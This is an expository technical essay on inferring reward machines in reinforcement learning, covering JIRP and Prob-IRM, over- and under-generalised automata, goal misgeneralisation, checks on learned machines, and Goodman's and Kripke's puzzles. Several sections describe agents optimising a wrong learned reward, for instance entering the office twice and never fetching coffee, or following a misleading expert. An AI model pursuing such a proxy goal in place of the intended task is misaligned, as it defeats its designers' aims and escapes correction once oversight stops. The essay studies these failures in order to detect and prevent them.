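An agent that follows its machine tests a wrongly predicted reward only if the route to that reward is at least as quick as the others. It has no reason to test a trace that the machine wrongly predicts will earn no reward. Every trace that the odd-number machine rewards does succeed, so an agent that follows it always gets the reward it expects. Only an unexpected reward, such as the one for cco, can show that this machine is wrong.

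JIRP also discards useful evidence because it stores only the episodes that contradict its current machine. Its first machine gave no rewards, so early failures such as oo and cc were consistent with it and JIRP did not keep them. Those two episodes would later have ruled out four of the six machines. Storing every episode would avoid this loss but make each inference slower.

### A guarantee in the limit

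Xu and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, JIRP eventually settles on a machine that gives the right rewards on every attainable trace, and that its policy converges to an optimal one. The proof requires three things. The learner must always return a smallest consistent machine, every action must keep a fixed minimum chance of being tried, and episodes must be long enough. The argument for the machine runs as follows:

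1. JIRP never deletes a stored trace, and each new machine fits all of them. A machine that a trace has refuted therefore never returns.
2. The true machine fits every sample, so a smallest consistent machine never has more states than the true one. There are finitely many machines of that size, so JIRP changes its machine only finitely often.
3. Suppose the last machine were wrong on some attainable trace. It would then also be wrong on one that fits into a single episode. With probability 1 the agent would produce that trace sooner or later, and JIRP would replace the machine, which contradicts the assumption that it was the last.

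For an environment with |S| states and a true machine with n states, the theorem assumes episodes of at least 2^(|S|+1) × (n + 1) − 1 steps. On a grid of 108 squares with a three-state machine, this is about 2.6 × 10³³ steps. Xu and colleagues used episodes of 1,000 steps in their experiments on a grid of that size.

The exponential comes from the proof step that converts the environment into a DFA that accepts exactly the attainable traces. Step 3 doesn't need this conversion. The side-by-side argument from the previous section shows that any difference appears within |S| × n² steps. For the coffee task this is 972, so 1,000 steps are enough.

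Episode length is therefore a smaller obstacle than the theorem suggests. The number of episodes matters more, because the guarantee does not limit how long the agent may keep a wrong machine. The guarantee also fails when a polynomial-time learner replaces the exact one, since that learner's machines can be larger than the true machine, and step 2 then fails. Xu and colleagues used such a learner, an adaptation of RPNI, in all their experiments, and the policies still converged to optimal ones within 100,000 to 400,000 training steps, depending on the scenario.

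### How training changes the odds

A trace can be missing because the environment cannot produce it, because it takes a long and unlikely series of moves, or because the policy has learned to avoid it. We can tell an unlikely trace from an avoided one by comparing an untrained agent with a trained one.

Suppose the untrained agent chooses each of its four moves with probability 1/4. The trained agent fetches coffee and delivers it, but on 10 per cent of its steps it picks a move at random (this is called ε-greedy exploration, with ε = 0.1). It then makes the move it thinks best with probability 0.925 and any other particular move with probability 0.025. The table gives the chance that an episode begins with the most direct route for each trace:

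| Trace | Moves | Moves against the trained policy | Untrained agent | Trained agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cco | 6 | 1 | 1 in 4,096 | 1 in 59 |
| oco | 8 | 2 | 1 in 65,536 | 1 in 2,600 |
| oo | 4 | 3 | 1 in 256 | 1 in 69,000 |
| ooco | 10 | 3 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 1 in 110,000 |

Other routes raise all these chances, especially for the untrained agent, which can wander for the rest of the episode, but the pattern is still clear. For the untrained agent, each extra move divides the chance by four, so long traces are improbable. For the trained agent, each move against its policy divides the chance by about 40, while other moves reduce it only slightly. Training makes cco much more common, because a single move against the policy near the coffee square is enough to produce it. Training also makes oo about 270 times rarer along this route, although oo is the shortest trace in the table.

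Many agents reduce their random exploration over time, which can break the guarantee because the convergence proof needs ε to stay above some fixed level. If ε is 1/n in episode n, for example, the chance that the agent ever takes the direct route for oo from the hundredth episode on is less than one in a million, however long it trains.

Errors in detecting events also make long traces harder to obtain. Parac and colleagues tested agents that had to visit a list of places in order, using sensors with 80 per cent confidence. The agents did well with up to three places, began to do worse with four and did much worse with five. The chance of recording a successful trace without a detection error falls exponentially with the length of the task.

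### Traces that the environment rules out

Some traces are impossible in the agent's environment, so more exploration cannot collect them. Parac and colleagues describe a version of the coffee task in which the agent can reach the office only after it has been to the coffee machine. A learner biased toward small machines then infers one that requires only the office visit. This smaller machine gives the right rewards in that building, but it also accepts traces that cannot occur there, in which the agent reaches the office without first visiting the coffee machine.

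One remedy, attributed to H. Hasanbeig and colleagues (2024), treats impossible traces as negative examples. The program looks for traces up to a chosen length that the learned machine accepts but the environment cannot produce, adds them to the sample, and infers again until none remain. For the coffee task, this would add the trace o and make the machine require the coffee visit again. However, a trace that the environment cannot produce would not necessarily fail the task. If the true task were only to enter the office, the same procedure would add a coffee visit that the task does not require.

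Some learners instead choose machines that predict which events can follow, as in the cookie task. This can make the machine much larger. *Hierarchies of Reward Machines* (Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues, 2023) compared several learners on a task whose smallest machine has four states and three edges. DeepSynth, a predictive learner, returned machines averaging 13.4 states and 93.2 edges. Almost any event could follow any other in that environment, so the extra structure reflected coincidences in the recorded traces.

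### Failures that disappear from the data

An agent that always succeeds records no dead ends (episodes that have ended in failure). It can still recover some incomplete traces, where the task is still open, from the beginnings of its successful traces. Parac and colleagues' program Prob-IRM adds these beginnings to the sample to prevent over-generalisation. But the only beginnings of co are ε and c, which give no information about an early office visit.

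The mixture of traces changes during training. In the full coffee task, stepping on a marked square (a decoration) is fatal, and an untrained agent does this more often than it delivers coffee. When Prob-IRM gave all examples the same weight, its first machine recorded only that decorations were fatal, not the task itself. Giving rarer classes more weight made learning faster and more stable. Later in training the balance reverses, because an agent that has learned to avoid decorations stops producing dead-end traces.

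Learners that must fit every example exactly, such as JIRP and ISA, give an old failure as much weight as a new one. ISA, the method in *Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning* (Furelos-Blanco and Law, 2020), alternates between learning a policy and inferring the smallest automaton, as JIRP does. Prob-IRM has to allow for sensor errors, so it may ignore a rare example as noise. An agent that learns to avoid a failure can therefore weaken Prob-IRM's evidence that the failure exists.

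A small example by Parac and colleagues shows how weights based on frequency can also make the machine unstable. The task is to visit A or B. The penalty for ignoring all examples is 10 points, divided according to how common each trace is, and the penalty for adding an edge to the machine is 6. After one visit to each place, ignoring B adds a penalty of 5, which is less than the penalty for another edge, so the learner keeps a machine that rewards only A. Another visit to B raises the penalty for ignoring it to about 7, and the learner switches to a machine that rewards only B. If the agent keeps alternating, the learner never settles on the correct machine, though each switch needs more evidence than the last, and the hundredth machine would take nearly three billion traces. Parac and colleagues consider endless cycling unlikely in practice, partly because trained policies settle into a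 narrow range of behaviour. That would stop the switching, but if the agent settled on visiting A, the learner would keep the machine that rewards only A.

### Examples made from the current machine

Parac and colleagues have Prob-IRM generate extra examples from its current machine to counter the bias towards near-optimal traces. It lists every path from the initial state to success or failure, turns all the subsequences of each path into traces, and uses the machine to label them. The three-state coffee machine has one such path, c then o, which gives co as a success and c and o as incomplete traces. The example o therefore stays in the sample even if episodes no longer start with an office visit. In the experiments, each generated example had a quarter of the weight of an observed one.

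*Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (Parać, Nodari and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier version of the program without this step. The 2026 paper compares Prob-IRM with and without generated examples on a task where the agent must touch a red, a green, a blue and a cyan ball in order, again with 80 per cent sensor confidence. The generated examples made learning substantially faster.

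These examples preserve the learner's current machine and cannot add information about the task. Suppose that machine rewards an office visit at any event except the first. One of its paths to success is o then o, so the program would generate oo as a success, although the agent has never seen oo succeed. The examples act like a Bayesian prior in favour of the current machine, whether it is right or wrong. They are useful in the situation they were designed for, when the machine is mostly right and noise could erase a rare but valid trace. Because the examples have low weight, observed traces can outweigh them, but only if the agent records traces that contradict them.

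Collecting more data before the loop begins can also weaken the bias. In the 2026 experiments on the coffee task, Prob-IRM needed to infer a machine only once. Parac and colleagues attribute this to the new version gathering more traces before its first inference, when no learned machine has yet narrowed the agent's behaviour.

### Getting the missing traces

Exploration bonuses give the agent extra reward for doing something it has rarely done. If the program counts how often each pair of machine state and event occurs, the first and second early office visits count as the same pair in the coffee machine, because the first visit leads back to the initial state. This reduces the bonus for oo, the trace the learner needs. Counting whole traces avoids this problem, but the number of possible traces doubles with each added event. A learner that keeps several candidate machines can instead give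 the bonus to traces on which their outputs differ.

The agent can also explore in larger steps, by choosing at random among skills it has already learned, such as reaching a certain object, and running each one to the end. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues tested this on grids where the agent gathers materials to make things. The agent needed 128 times as many episodes to collect its first successes with single moves as with skills in a four-room grid with lava, and 53 times as many in an open grid with lava. On the coffee grid, an agent that chose at random between "enter the coffee square" and "enter the office" would start one episode in four with oo. Skills helped less where there were no dead ends and episodes were long.

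Resets let the agent return to a chosen point and try a different continuation. If a simulator can restore the moment after the first o, the agent can easily test a second office visit, provided the simulator also restores everything that depends on the history. Without saved states, the agent must repeat its moves, as in the method for noisy rewards in *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines*. Replay is unreliable when moves can go wrong. In the office experiments by Xu and colleagues, one move in ten slipped sideways, so an exact replay of 20 moves would succeed about 12 per cent of the time.

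An agent can learn some facts about a task only by failing deliberately. If d stands for stepping on a decoration, the dead end d shows that decorations are fatal before the agent gets the coffee, but it still fits a machine that allows them afterwards. To rule out that machine, the agent also needs the dead end cd, where it gets the coffee and then steps on a decoration. In general it may need one failure for each combination of machine state and fatal event. These failures are easy to collect in simulation but may be unacceptable for a physical robot. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues reduce the number by sharing dead ends across tasks, which assumes that whatever ends one task in failure also does so in the others.

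A trace that is unattainable in one environment may be attainable in another. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues learn each task from traces in several randomly generated maps, ten per run in their experiments. The coffee square may block the way to the office on one map but not on another. A change of map can also lead the agent's own policy to expose a wrong machine. If the machine rewards an office visit at any event except the first, and the office is near but the coffee square is far away, the agent tries oo, as in the earlier example, and refutes the machine without any exploration. No map leads the policy to refute the machine that requires an odd number of coffee visits, because every trace that this machine rewards also succeeds under the true task.

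## What does an agent do when its learned automaton generalises wrongly?

A wrong machine can accept traces that the true task rejects, reject traces that the true task accepts, or do both. Two of the six coffee machines each make one of these mistakes. The not-first machine rewards an office visit at any event except the first. It is over-generalised because it accepts oo as well as every true success. The odd-coffee machine, in which a second coffee cancels the first, is under-generalised. It accepts only true successes but rejects cco, which is also a true success.

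Suppose that an agent maximises the reward from one of these machines instead of the true reward. Its moves always work, success earns 1, and a reward on step t is worth 0.9ᵗ. (The earlier examples did not discount the first step. This multiplies every return by the same factor, so it does not affect which plan is best.)

### When the office is close and the coffee is far

The short corridor is the three-square one described earlier, where the not-first machine and the true machine lead to the same behaviour. Its coffee square is one step from the start, and its office is one step further on. In the split corridor, the office is two steps to the left of the start and the coffee square is five steps to the right.

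| Corridor | Plan | Steps | Return under the not-first machine | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Coffee, then office | 2 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Split | Office, step out, office again | 4 | 0.656 | 0 |
| Split | Coffee, then office | 12 | 0.282 | 0.282 |

In the split corridor, the not-first machine makes it best to enter the office twice, so a fully trained agent does this and never fetches coffee. An untrained agent moving at random would sometimes deliver coffee.

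The distance to the office does not affect the agent's choice. If the office is a steps in one direction and the coffee square is b steps in the other, entering the office twice takes a + 2 steps and the real task takes a + 2b. The wrong plan is faster whenever the coffee square is more than one step away.

### When a second coffee cancels the first

Suppose a corridor has a coffee square one step from the start, another at three steps and the office at four. Walking straight through produces cco and completes the true task in four steps, for a return of 0.656. Under the odd-coffee machine, this walk gets no reward. The agent's best plan is to step onto the first coffee square, step back, step on again and then walk through to the office. This produces ccco in six steps, for a return of 0.531. The agent still delivers coffee, but takes two more steps than it needs to.

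If the agent can undo every move and does not start on a coffee square, it can always add one coffee visit in this way. The odd-coffee machine then adds at most two steps, which lowers the return by at most 19 per cent of the best possible.

One-way doors remove this remedy. If the agent can only move towards the office or stay where it is, the only trace that reaches the office is cco. Every plan then has a return of 0 under the odd-coffee machine, although the agent could still earn 0.656 on the true task. The machine gives it no reason to move, and if moving carries a small penalty, its best plan is to stay at the start. Someone who trusted the machine would conclude that the task was impossible in this corridor.

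### Why the two errors have different costs

For every plan, an over-generalised machine predicts a return at least as high as the true one, and sometimes higher. An optimiser looks for the plan with the highest predicted return, so it tends to choose plans that the machine overvalues. A single wrongly accepted trace is enough to mislead it if following that trace is quicker than completing the real task.

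With an under-generalised machine, the predicted return is a lower bound on the return the agent actually gets. The agent can still perform well if the machine accepts one quick trace. The agent loses the difference in return between the best plan for the true task and the best plan the machine accepts. This loss can be the whole return, as with the one-way doors, but the agent does not mistake some other behaviour for success.

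The coffee machine that rewards the office at even-numbered events makes both mistakes, accepting oo and rejecting cco, so it has no such guarantee.

The roles of over- and under-generalisation reverse when the automaton accepts the traces that the agent must avoid. The dangerous error is still the one that makes a bad trace look acceptable, but that error is now under-generalisation. Suppose a learner under-generalises by inferring, as in the earlier example, that decorations are fatal only before the agent has coffee. If crossing a decoration after the coffee square shortens the delivery from seven steps to three, the predicted return rises from 0.478 to 0.729, so the agent crosses it and fails. An over-generalised prohibition, such as one that also bans harmless squares, only causes detours or makes the task look impossible.

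### The machine as memory or as the reward

Whether an agent's experience corrects its machine depends on where the agent's reward comes from. In JIRP, Xu and colleagues use the machine as memory, while the environment provides the reward for each step. In the split corridor, an agent with the not-first machine would enter the office twice, receive 0 where the machine predicted 1, and store the episode as a counterexample. To save computing time, Xu and colleagues infer a new machine only once every 30 or 100 episodes in their experiments, so the agent may repeat the mistake in the meantime.

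JIRP does use the machine's own rewards in one place. After each step, it also updates the q-values for the machine states that the agent is not in, as though the agent had been in them and received the rewards that the machine predicts. An over-generalised machine can therefore give these states values based on rewards that don't exist, which makes the agent more likely to try the trace that refutes the machine.

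When the machine serves only as memory, over-generalisation is therefore easier to correct. Under-generalisation can last much longer because the agent avoids the traces that would reveal it. If the machine replaces the reward, however, the agent in the split corridor receives 1 for every oo, as predicted, so no counterexample ever appears.

Prob-IRM, the program by Parac and colleagues, combines the two arrangements. It trains the policy on the learned machine's reward, but it also assumes that a reliable outside source, such as a human supervisor, reports how each episode ended. The machine's error is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true outcome. If it gave success a probability of 90 per cent and the task is unfinished, the error is −ln 0.1, or 2.3. Prob-IRM considers a new machine when the average error exceeds 0.6, which corresponds to a typical probability of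 about 55 per cent for the true outcome. If the supervisor stops reporting, the agent can go on collecting the machine's reward, but nothing triggers a correction.

A further option is to add the two rewards together. Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues (2025), in *ARM-FM*, do this with reward machines that a language model writes from a description of the task. They note that well-designed machines preserve the optimal policy of the original task. A badly designed one may not. In the split corridor, suppose that the not-first machine pays 1 when it registers success, the environment pays 1 for a real delivery, and the episode continues until that delivery:

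- If the agent fetches the coffee first, it collects both rewards on step 12, for a total of 0.565.
- If it enters the office twice and then fetches the coffee, it collects the machine's reward on step 4 and the real one on step 18, for a total of 0.806.

The agent chooses the second plan, which completes the true task six steps late and reduces its true return from 0.282 to 0.150. If the machine could also end the episode, the agent would stop after oo and never deliver coffee.

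Potential-based shaping avoids this problem. If the learned machine supplies only the potentials and the environment supplies the reward, errors in the machine can slow learning but cannot make a false success worth more than a real one.

### Experiments with wrong machines

Parac and colleagues compared Prob-IRM with ISA, which assumes its sensor readings are correct. They used five sets of ten random office maps and set the confidence of the sensor for the first required event to 100, 90 or 80 per cent. With perfect sensors, ISA performed well on the coffee task. With noise, its performance dropped substantially, and it failed to converge on the task of visiting four places in order. Prob-IRM completed the coffee task at all three noise levels. The difference in results reflects both how the two programs infer machines and how they track the current machine state, so it does not measure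 the effect of wrong machines alone.

A preference for small machines can also cause failures. On a task that required both coffee and mail, Parac and colleagues varied the total penalty for ignoring examples, which was 3,200 by default. When the total was 100 or 200, Prob-IRM returned compact machines that did not solve the task reliably. Higher totals gave better results but more variation between runs.

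A machine that states the task correctly is not always the best one to run on unreliable sensors. In another of their experiments, the learned machine did better than the correct, handwritten one. All the sensors in the coffee task were noisy, so the agent tracked a probability for each machine state. With the handwritten machine, small chances of a false coffee detection followed by a false office detection added up over an episode. The program ends an episode once the probability of either success or failure reaches 50 per cent, so some episodes ended too early. This error built up more slowly with the learned machine, which led to higher returns.

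### A learned reward that leads into lava

Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, show how a small change to the environment can expose a wrong objective. Their agent must reach a recharging square on a grid without touching lava. From demonstrations, they learned an ordinary reward function based on whether a square was lava or a recharging square and whether the agent was wet. With a discount factor of 0.69, an agent maximising this reward avoided the lava and recharged.

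They then removed one recharging square and kept the reward and the discount factor. The path with the highest return now went through lava, although a safe path existed. At this discount factor, a reward delayed by five steps keeps only 16 per cent of its value, so the gain from a shortcut can outweigh a finite penalty. Another discount factor could have prevented the failure, but someone would have had to notice the problem and make the change.

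Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues argue for learning a yes-or-no specification instead. If every trace that touches lava fails, no shortcut can compensate for touching it. Their later method, *DISS*, has the same motivation, and they list robustness to changes in the workspace among the advantages of specifications. The abstract rule carries over when the environment changes, though it then corresponds to a different set of traces, as *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (2019) points out. This helps if the learned rule is right, but the not-first machine also carries over to the split corridor, where it rewards oo.

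### Goal misgeneralisation

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a well-known example from a video game. During training, the agent earned a reward only for collecting a coin, which was always at the end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

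*Institutional AI* (2026) describes a case closer to a task automaton. An agent had to visit spheres in a certain order and trained alongside a red expert that did so correctly. The agent learned to follow the expert. When the researchers replaced the expert with one that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it too, despite receiving negative rewards.

The reward in these experiments was correct, but the policy generalised wrongly. This can also happen with a perfect automaton. An agent trained only in the short corridor may have learned to walk right, and it would do the same in the split corridor even if its machine were the true one. With the not-first machine, the objective is wrong, and a policy that optimises it better makes the outcome worse. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) gives an example of a wrong objective, a learned reward for driving that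 credits braking when the dashboard's brake indicator is on. The two failures can be impossible to tell apart from the agent's behaviour. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) notes that two goals may produce the same behaviour throughout training and different behaviour elsewhere.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies training a policy to minimise its worst regret across environments instead of maximising its average return. Regret is the best possible return in an environment minus the return the policy achieves. Suppose that 99 per cent of training episodes use the short corridor and 1 per cent use the split one. A policy that heads for the office and re-enters it if nothing happens earns 0.81 in the short corridor and 0 in the split one. Its average return is only 0.003 below the best possible, a gap that approximate training can easily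 miss. Its regret in the split corridor is 0.282, which is large enough that training against the worst regret would not miss it.

The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation can persist when an agent approximately maximises average return, but not when it approximately minimises the worst expected regret. In its grid-world experiments, training on randomly varied environments led to misgeneralisation. Current regret-based methods were more robust, though they did not always find the policy the theory requires. These results depend on having the true reward. If the reward comes from the not-first machine instead, entering the office twice is optimal in the split corridor, so its regret is 0.

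### Checking a learned machine

The most familiar check is to infer the machine from some of the recorded traces and compare its outputs with the recorded ones on the rest. This can catch a machine that has fitted noise, but it does not help if the same trained policy produced all the traces, because the not-first machine fits any number of co episodes. Episodes from an untrained agent are more useful. On the coffee grid, each has at least a 1 in 256 chance of beginning with oo, so about 770 episodes have at least a 95 per cent chance of including one that does.

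A designer can also read a small automaton directly, unlike a reward stored in a neural network. It helps to label each transition with the number of recorded episodes that used it. An agent that always runs co uses only two of the four transitions that matter, so the other two are guesses by the inference program. It also helps to list the shortest successful traces. Among traces of up to three events, the true task accepts co, cco and oco. The not-first machine also accepts oo, which a reader would probably question. The odd-coffee machine's list lacks cco, and an omission is easier to miss.

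Event detection needs checking too. In one test by Parac and colleagues, trained classifiers detected the events. Their average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines missed and false detections, were 0.94 for coffee, 0.72 for the office and 0.59 for decorations. With these classifiers, the agent performed suboptimally even when it used the handwritten machine.

Creus Castanver and colleagues partly automate the reading. One language model writes the machine, another criticises it over several rounds, and a person may approve or correct the result. They also had several open models write machines for 1,000 tasks and used a language model to judge them. Larger models produced syntactically correct machines much more reliably, but a machine can be syntactically correct and still generalise wrongly, as the not-first machine does.

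The agent can check more systematically by testing the shortest traces on which candidate machines differ. A program can find these by running two machines side by side, as before, and trying shorter traces first. The not-first machine first differs from the true task on oo, and the odd-coffee machine first differs from it on cco.

If the learner returned only one machine, the program can make rivals by redirecting one transition at a time. The not-first machine has four transitions before success, each with two other possible targets, which gives eight rivals. The six traces c, o, cc, co, oo and cco distinguish it from all eight. Someone who knows the task can label these traces without running any episodes, and would reject oo. These traces would not reveal a missing fourth state, because detecting one requires larger rivals and longer traces.

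This check can include traces that the training environment cannot produce, such as oo in the short corridor. A person can label each one, which avoids the mistakes caused by treating every impossible trace as a failure.

New layouts test the machine and the policy together. They should be layouts where the candidates lead to different plans, as in the split corridor, where the coffee square is out of the way. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar design. It places trained agents in unfamiliar environments that contain two objects and records which one they pursue.

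Someone still has to judge the outcome against the true task, because checking it against the learned machine would not reveal that machine's errors. If the machine over-generalises, very few judgements may be enough. A trained agent in the split corridor enters the office twice in every episode, so any single episode reveals the error. Watching an agent with the odd-coffee machine reveals much less, because every delivery is genuine. An observer would have to notice the extra steps or ask why the agent sometimes does not set out at all.

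## Do Goodman's and Kripke's puzzles apply to inferring a task rule?

Every check on a learned machine requires someone to judge traces against the true task, and a person can judge only finitely many. Two philosophical puzzles concern the traces no one has judged. Nelson Goodman asked why past cases support one generalisation rather than another that fits them equally well. Saul Kripke, drawing on Ludwig Wittgenstein, asked what makes it true that a person was following one rule rather than another that matches it in every case so far.

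### Green and grue

Goodman presented his riddle in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). Suppose that every emerald examined before a certain future date has been green. A thing is "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before that date, or if it is blue and nobody does. All the emeralds examined so far are then both green and grue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014) explains that the evidence supports "all emeralds are grue" to the same degree as "all emeralds are green". But the first generalisation implies that any emerald first examined after the date will be blue, while the second implies that it will be green.

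Goodman argued that we can't reject "grue" just because its definition mentions a date, since which definitions mention a date depends on the words a language starts with. He introduced a second word, "bleen", for things that are blue if examined before the date and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to mention the date to define "green", as "grue if examined before the date, and bleen otherwise".

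### A task that switches to tea

The automaton version adds a tea square to the coffee task, with the event t for entering it. In the switch task, the agent must still collect a drink and then enter the office, but coffee counts only if the agent collects it within the first 100 events, and tea counts only after that. The two tasks agree on every trace of up to 101 events. They disagree, for example, on 100 office visits followed by a coffee visit and another office visit.

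The smallest automaton for the coffee task still has three states. The smallest for the switch task has 103: 101 to count from 0 to 100 events without the right drink, one for waiting and one for success. A learner that prefers small automata will therefore choose the coffee task.

Suppose each event after the first 100 carries a mark. A three-state machine can then express the switch task, because unmarked coffee and marked tea both lead to the waiting state. Alternatively, the learner might read two events defined in Goodman's style. Event x means entering the coffee square within the first 100 events or the tea square afterwards, and event y means the reverse. The switch task is then "x, then the office".

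| Events the learner reads | States for the coffee task | States for the switch task |
|---|---|---|
| c, t and o | 3 | 103 |
| c, t and o, marked after the first 100 events | 3 | 3 |
| x, y and o | 103 | 3 |

The episodes are the same in all three rows, but the preference for fewer states selects the coffee task in the first row, leaves a tie in the second and selects the switch task in the third. The choice of events, which is made before the agent records any traces, determines the result.

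### Familiar words and natural properties

Goodman's own solution appeals to past usage. People have used "green" in many predictions and "grue" in hardly any, so "green" is better entrenched. When two conflicting hypotheses have done equally well, the one with better-entrenched words overrides the other. If neither overrides the other, Goodman's rule is to project neither to new cases.

Entrenchment favours c over x because people have long talked about coffee. It doesn't exclude every task that switches, because "coffee in the morning and tea in the afternoon" also uses familiar words. It also doesn't help choose among the six three-state machines that fit the first four coffee traces. "Enter the office, but not as the first event" contains no strange words, so entrenchment gives no reason to reject it. The solution also describes how people choose their words but doesn't show that their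 choices lead to the truth.

Speaks (2006) lists unnaturalness among the possible faults of "grue" in *Goodman's new riddle of induction*. David Lewis developed this idea in the 1980s, arguing that some properties mark real similarities between things while others group them arbitrarily. Two visits to the coffee square resemble each other whenever they occur, but x groups an early coffee visit with a late tea visit. This difference is a reason to prefer c, and it does not depend on how people talk.

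The reason is stronger for laws of nature than for tasks. People often set tasks with boundaries not found in nature, such as office hours and spending limits, so an arbitrary switch may be what someone wants. Naturalness also does not help choose among the six coffee machines, because they all read the same two natural events.

### How much can a change of language cost?

A simplicity prior can measure a task by the length of the shortest program that computes its verdicts, instead of by the number of states. The invariance theorem of algorithmic information limits how much this length depends on the programming language. For any two general-purpose languages A and B, there is a constant k such that

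K_A(s) ≤ K_B(s) + k for every s,

where K_A(s) and K_B(s) are the lengths of the shortest programs for s. The constant is the length of a program in A that runs programs written in B, so it does not depend on s.

State counts have no such additive limit. To translate a machine from x and y to c and t, we can run it alongside a counter with 101 states, which may multiply the number of states by 101. A program can store the number 100 in about seven bits, so the switch increases program length much less than it can increase the state count.

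The theorem still doesn't determine which task is simpler. Suppose k is 20 bits in both directions. The coffee program could be 20 bits shorter than the switch program in one language and 20 bits longer in the other. A prior of 2^(−length) would then favour the coffee task by about a million to one in the first language and the switch task by the same odds in the second. Enough evidence that distinguishes the tasks can overcome any fixed constant, but no trace of up to 101 events distinguishes them, so a million such episodes would leave the odds unchanged.

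### Fewer changes of mind

Learning theorists have a reply that does not depend on vocabulary. They compare learners by how reliably they reach the truth and how often they change their guess on the way.

The candidates are the coffee task and a series of switch tasks, one for each possible switching point. The agent tests coffee followed by the office, then the same trace with one office visit in front, then with two, and so on. Under the coffee task, every test succeeds. If the switch comes after event N, the first N tests succeed and the next one fails, so the agent learns N.

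A learner that guesses the coffee task until a test fails changes its guess at most once. Another learner might begin by guessing that the switch comes after event 100. If the 101st test succeeds, it must drop that guess and eventually guess the coffee task, or it would never identify that task if it were correct. A later test could then fail and force a second change.

*Means-Ends Epistemology* (Schulte, 2001) gives the corresponding result for emeralds, which Schulte proved with Kevin Kelly. Projecting "green" until a blue emerald appears is the only method that meets three conditions. It always reaches the truth, no other method that does so is at least as fast in every case and faster in some, and the maximum number of times it changes its guess is as low as possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) points out that a speaker of the grue-bleen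 language would reach the same conclusion, because translating the guesses does not change which observations refute them.

The same article describes a measure of simplicity that does not depend on language. A hypothesis gets rank 0 if some finite set of observations can prove it, given the alternatives. The procedure removes these hypotheses, gives rank 1 to those that observations can prove among the rest, and so on. A higher rank means a simpler hypothesis. Each switch task has rank 0, because the first failed test proves it. The coffee task has rank 1, because no finite number of successes can prove it while the switch tasks remain as alternatives.

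The ranking depends on the alternatives. David Chart gave a version of the riddle where the same analysis recommends "grue" after a sample of green emeralds. The same thing can happen with the coffee task. Suppose the only candidates are the coffee task, a permanent switch after event 100, and tasks that switch then but return to coffee at some later event. If the learner starts with the permanent switch, it needs at most one change, because success on the 101st test proves the coffee task and a success after a run of failures proves a return to coffee. If the learner starts with the coffee task, it may need two changes, first to the permanent switch and then to a return. The method therefore recommends the permanent switch from the beginning.

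In *What To Believe and What To Take Seriously*, Schulte accepts Chart's construction. He replies that the construction shows the method has no bias towards "green", and that the method selects among given hypotheses but does not determine which ones to take seriously.

This leaves two important cases unanswered for task automata. If the candidates are the six coffee machines, a few traces can prove any one of them, so all have rank 0. A learner then minimises changes by making no guess until only one machine remains. If every regular language is a candidate, no finite sample proves any of them, so the ranking procedure cannot start. A learner may also need any number of changes, and Schulte notes that minimising the maximum number of changes has no interesting consequences in such cases.

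The result also depends on which changes count. Genin and Kelly studied a measure that penalises a learner only for replacing a true hypothesis with a false one. By that measure, a learner that guesses one false switch task after another incurs no penalty, provided it keeps the coffee task once it has adopted it.

### Plus and quus

Kripke's puzzle, from *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), is about arithmetic. Suppose that you have never added numbers as large as 57, and someone asks for 68 + 57. You answer 125. A sceptic says that you should have answered 5, because by "plus" you have always meant "quus", defined as

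x quus y = x + y if x and y are both below 57, and 5 otherwise.

All your past answers fit both functions. The sceptic agrees that the suggestion is wild, but asks what fact about you makes it false.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* stresses that the question is whether there was any fact about what you meant, not whether you have enough evidence of it. The sceptic allows you perfect memory and complete knowledge of your past behaviour and thoughts. If even that doesn't show that you meant plus, the sceptic concludes that there was no such fact.

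In the coffee example, Goodman would ask whether the recorded traces support the coffee task or the switch task, and one further episode of 102 events could separate the two. Kripke would ask what made the coffee task the one the designer intended, when she had never considered an episode that long. Running the reward program on another episode cannot answer Kripke's question, because the program may not compute what she intended.

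Two natural answers fail for this reason. The designer might point to a machine that gives the verdicts, but a machine can malfunction, and deciding which outputs are malfunctions requires knowing what it was meant to do. She might also say that the coffee task is simpler. Its simplicity may be a reason to believe she intended it, but it doesn't make that belief true.

Writing the automaton down does not satisfy the sceptic either. The sceptic can say that "coffee leads to the waiting state" may have meant that coffee does so for the first 100 events and tea does afterwards. The designer can add an instruction that excludes this reading, but the sceptic can reinterpret the new instruction in the same way.

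### What the designer would have said

According to the dispositional answer, the designer intended the coffee task if she would have given its verdicts when asked. She need not have thought about 100 early office visits. It is enough that she would have called the later delivery a success. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets out three objections:

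- Dispositions are finite. If the switch came after ten billion events, reading the trace at one event per second would take more than 300 years. The designer has no disposition to judge it, so her dispositions fit both tasks.
- People make systematic mistakes. Suppose the designer always overlooks a coffee visit that comes after the first 50 events. The dispositional answer implies that her task really has a 50-event limit. To call this a mistake, we must already know what she meant.
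- A disposition describes what she would say, whereas a rule determines what she should say.

Simon Blackburn answered the first objection by comparing people with a fragile glass. The glass is disposed to break on a distant star, although it could never survive the journey. A person may likewise have an extended disposition to repeat a familiar procedure in cases beyond her reach. This reply is attractive for an automaton because it has so few transitions. With two events, the coffee machine has only six, and the designer could have a disposition for each.

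But she must apply the same transitions after ten billion events as after ten, and the sceptic asks what makes that the correct way to continue. Paul Boghossian also objected to the comparison itself. He argued that the glass would still be an ordinary glass on the distant star, but a person who could handle arbitrarily large numbers might need a brain the size of the universe.

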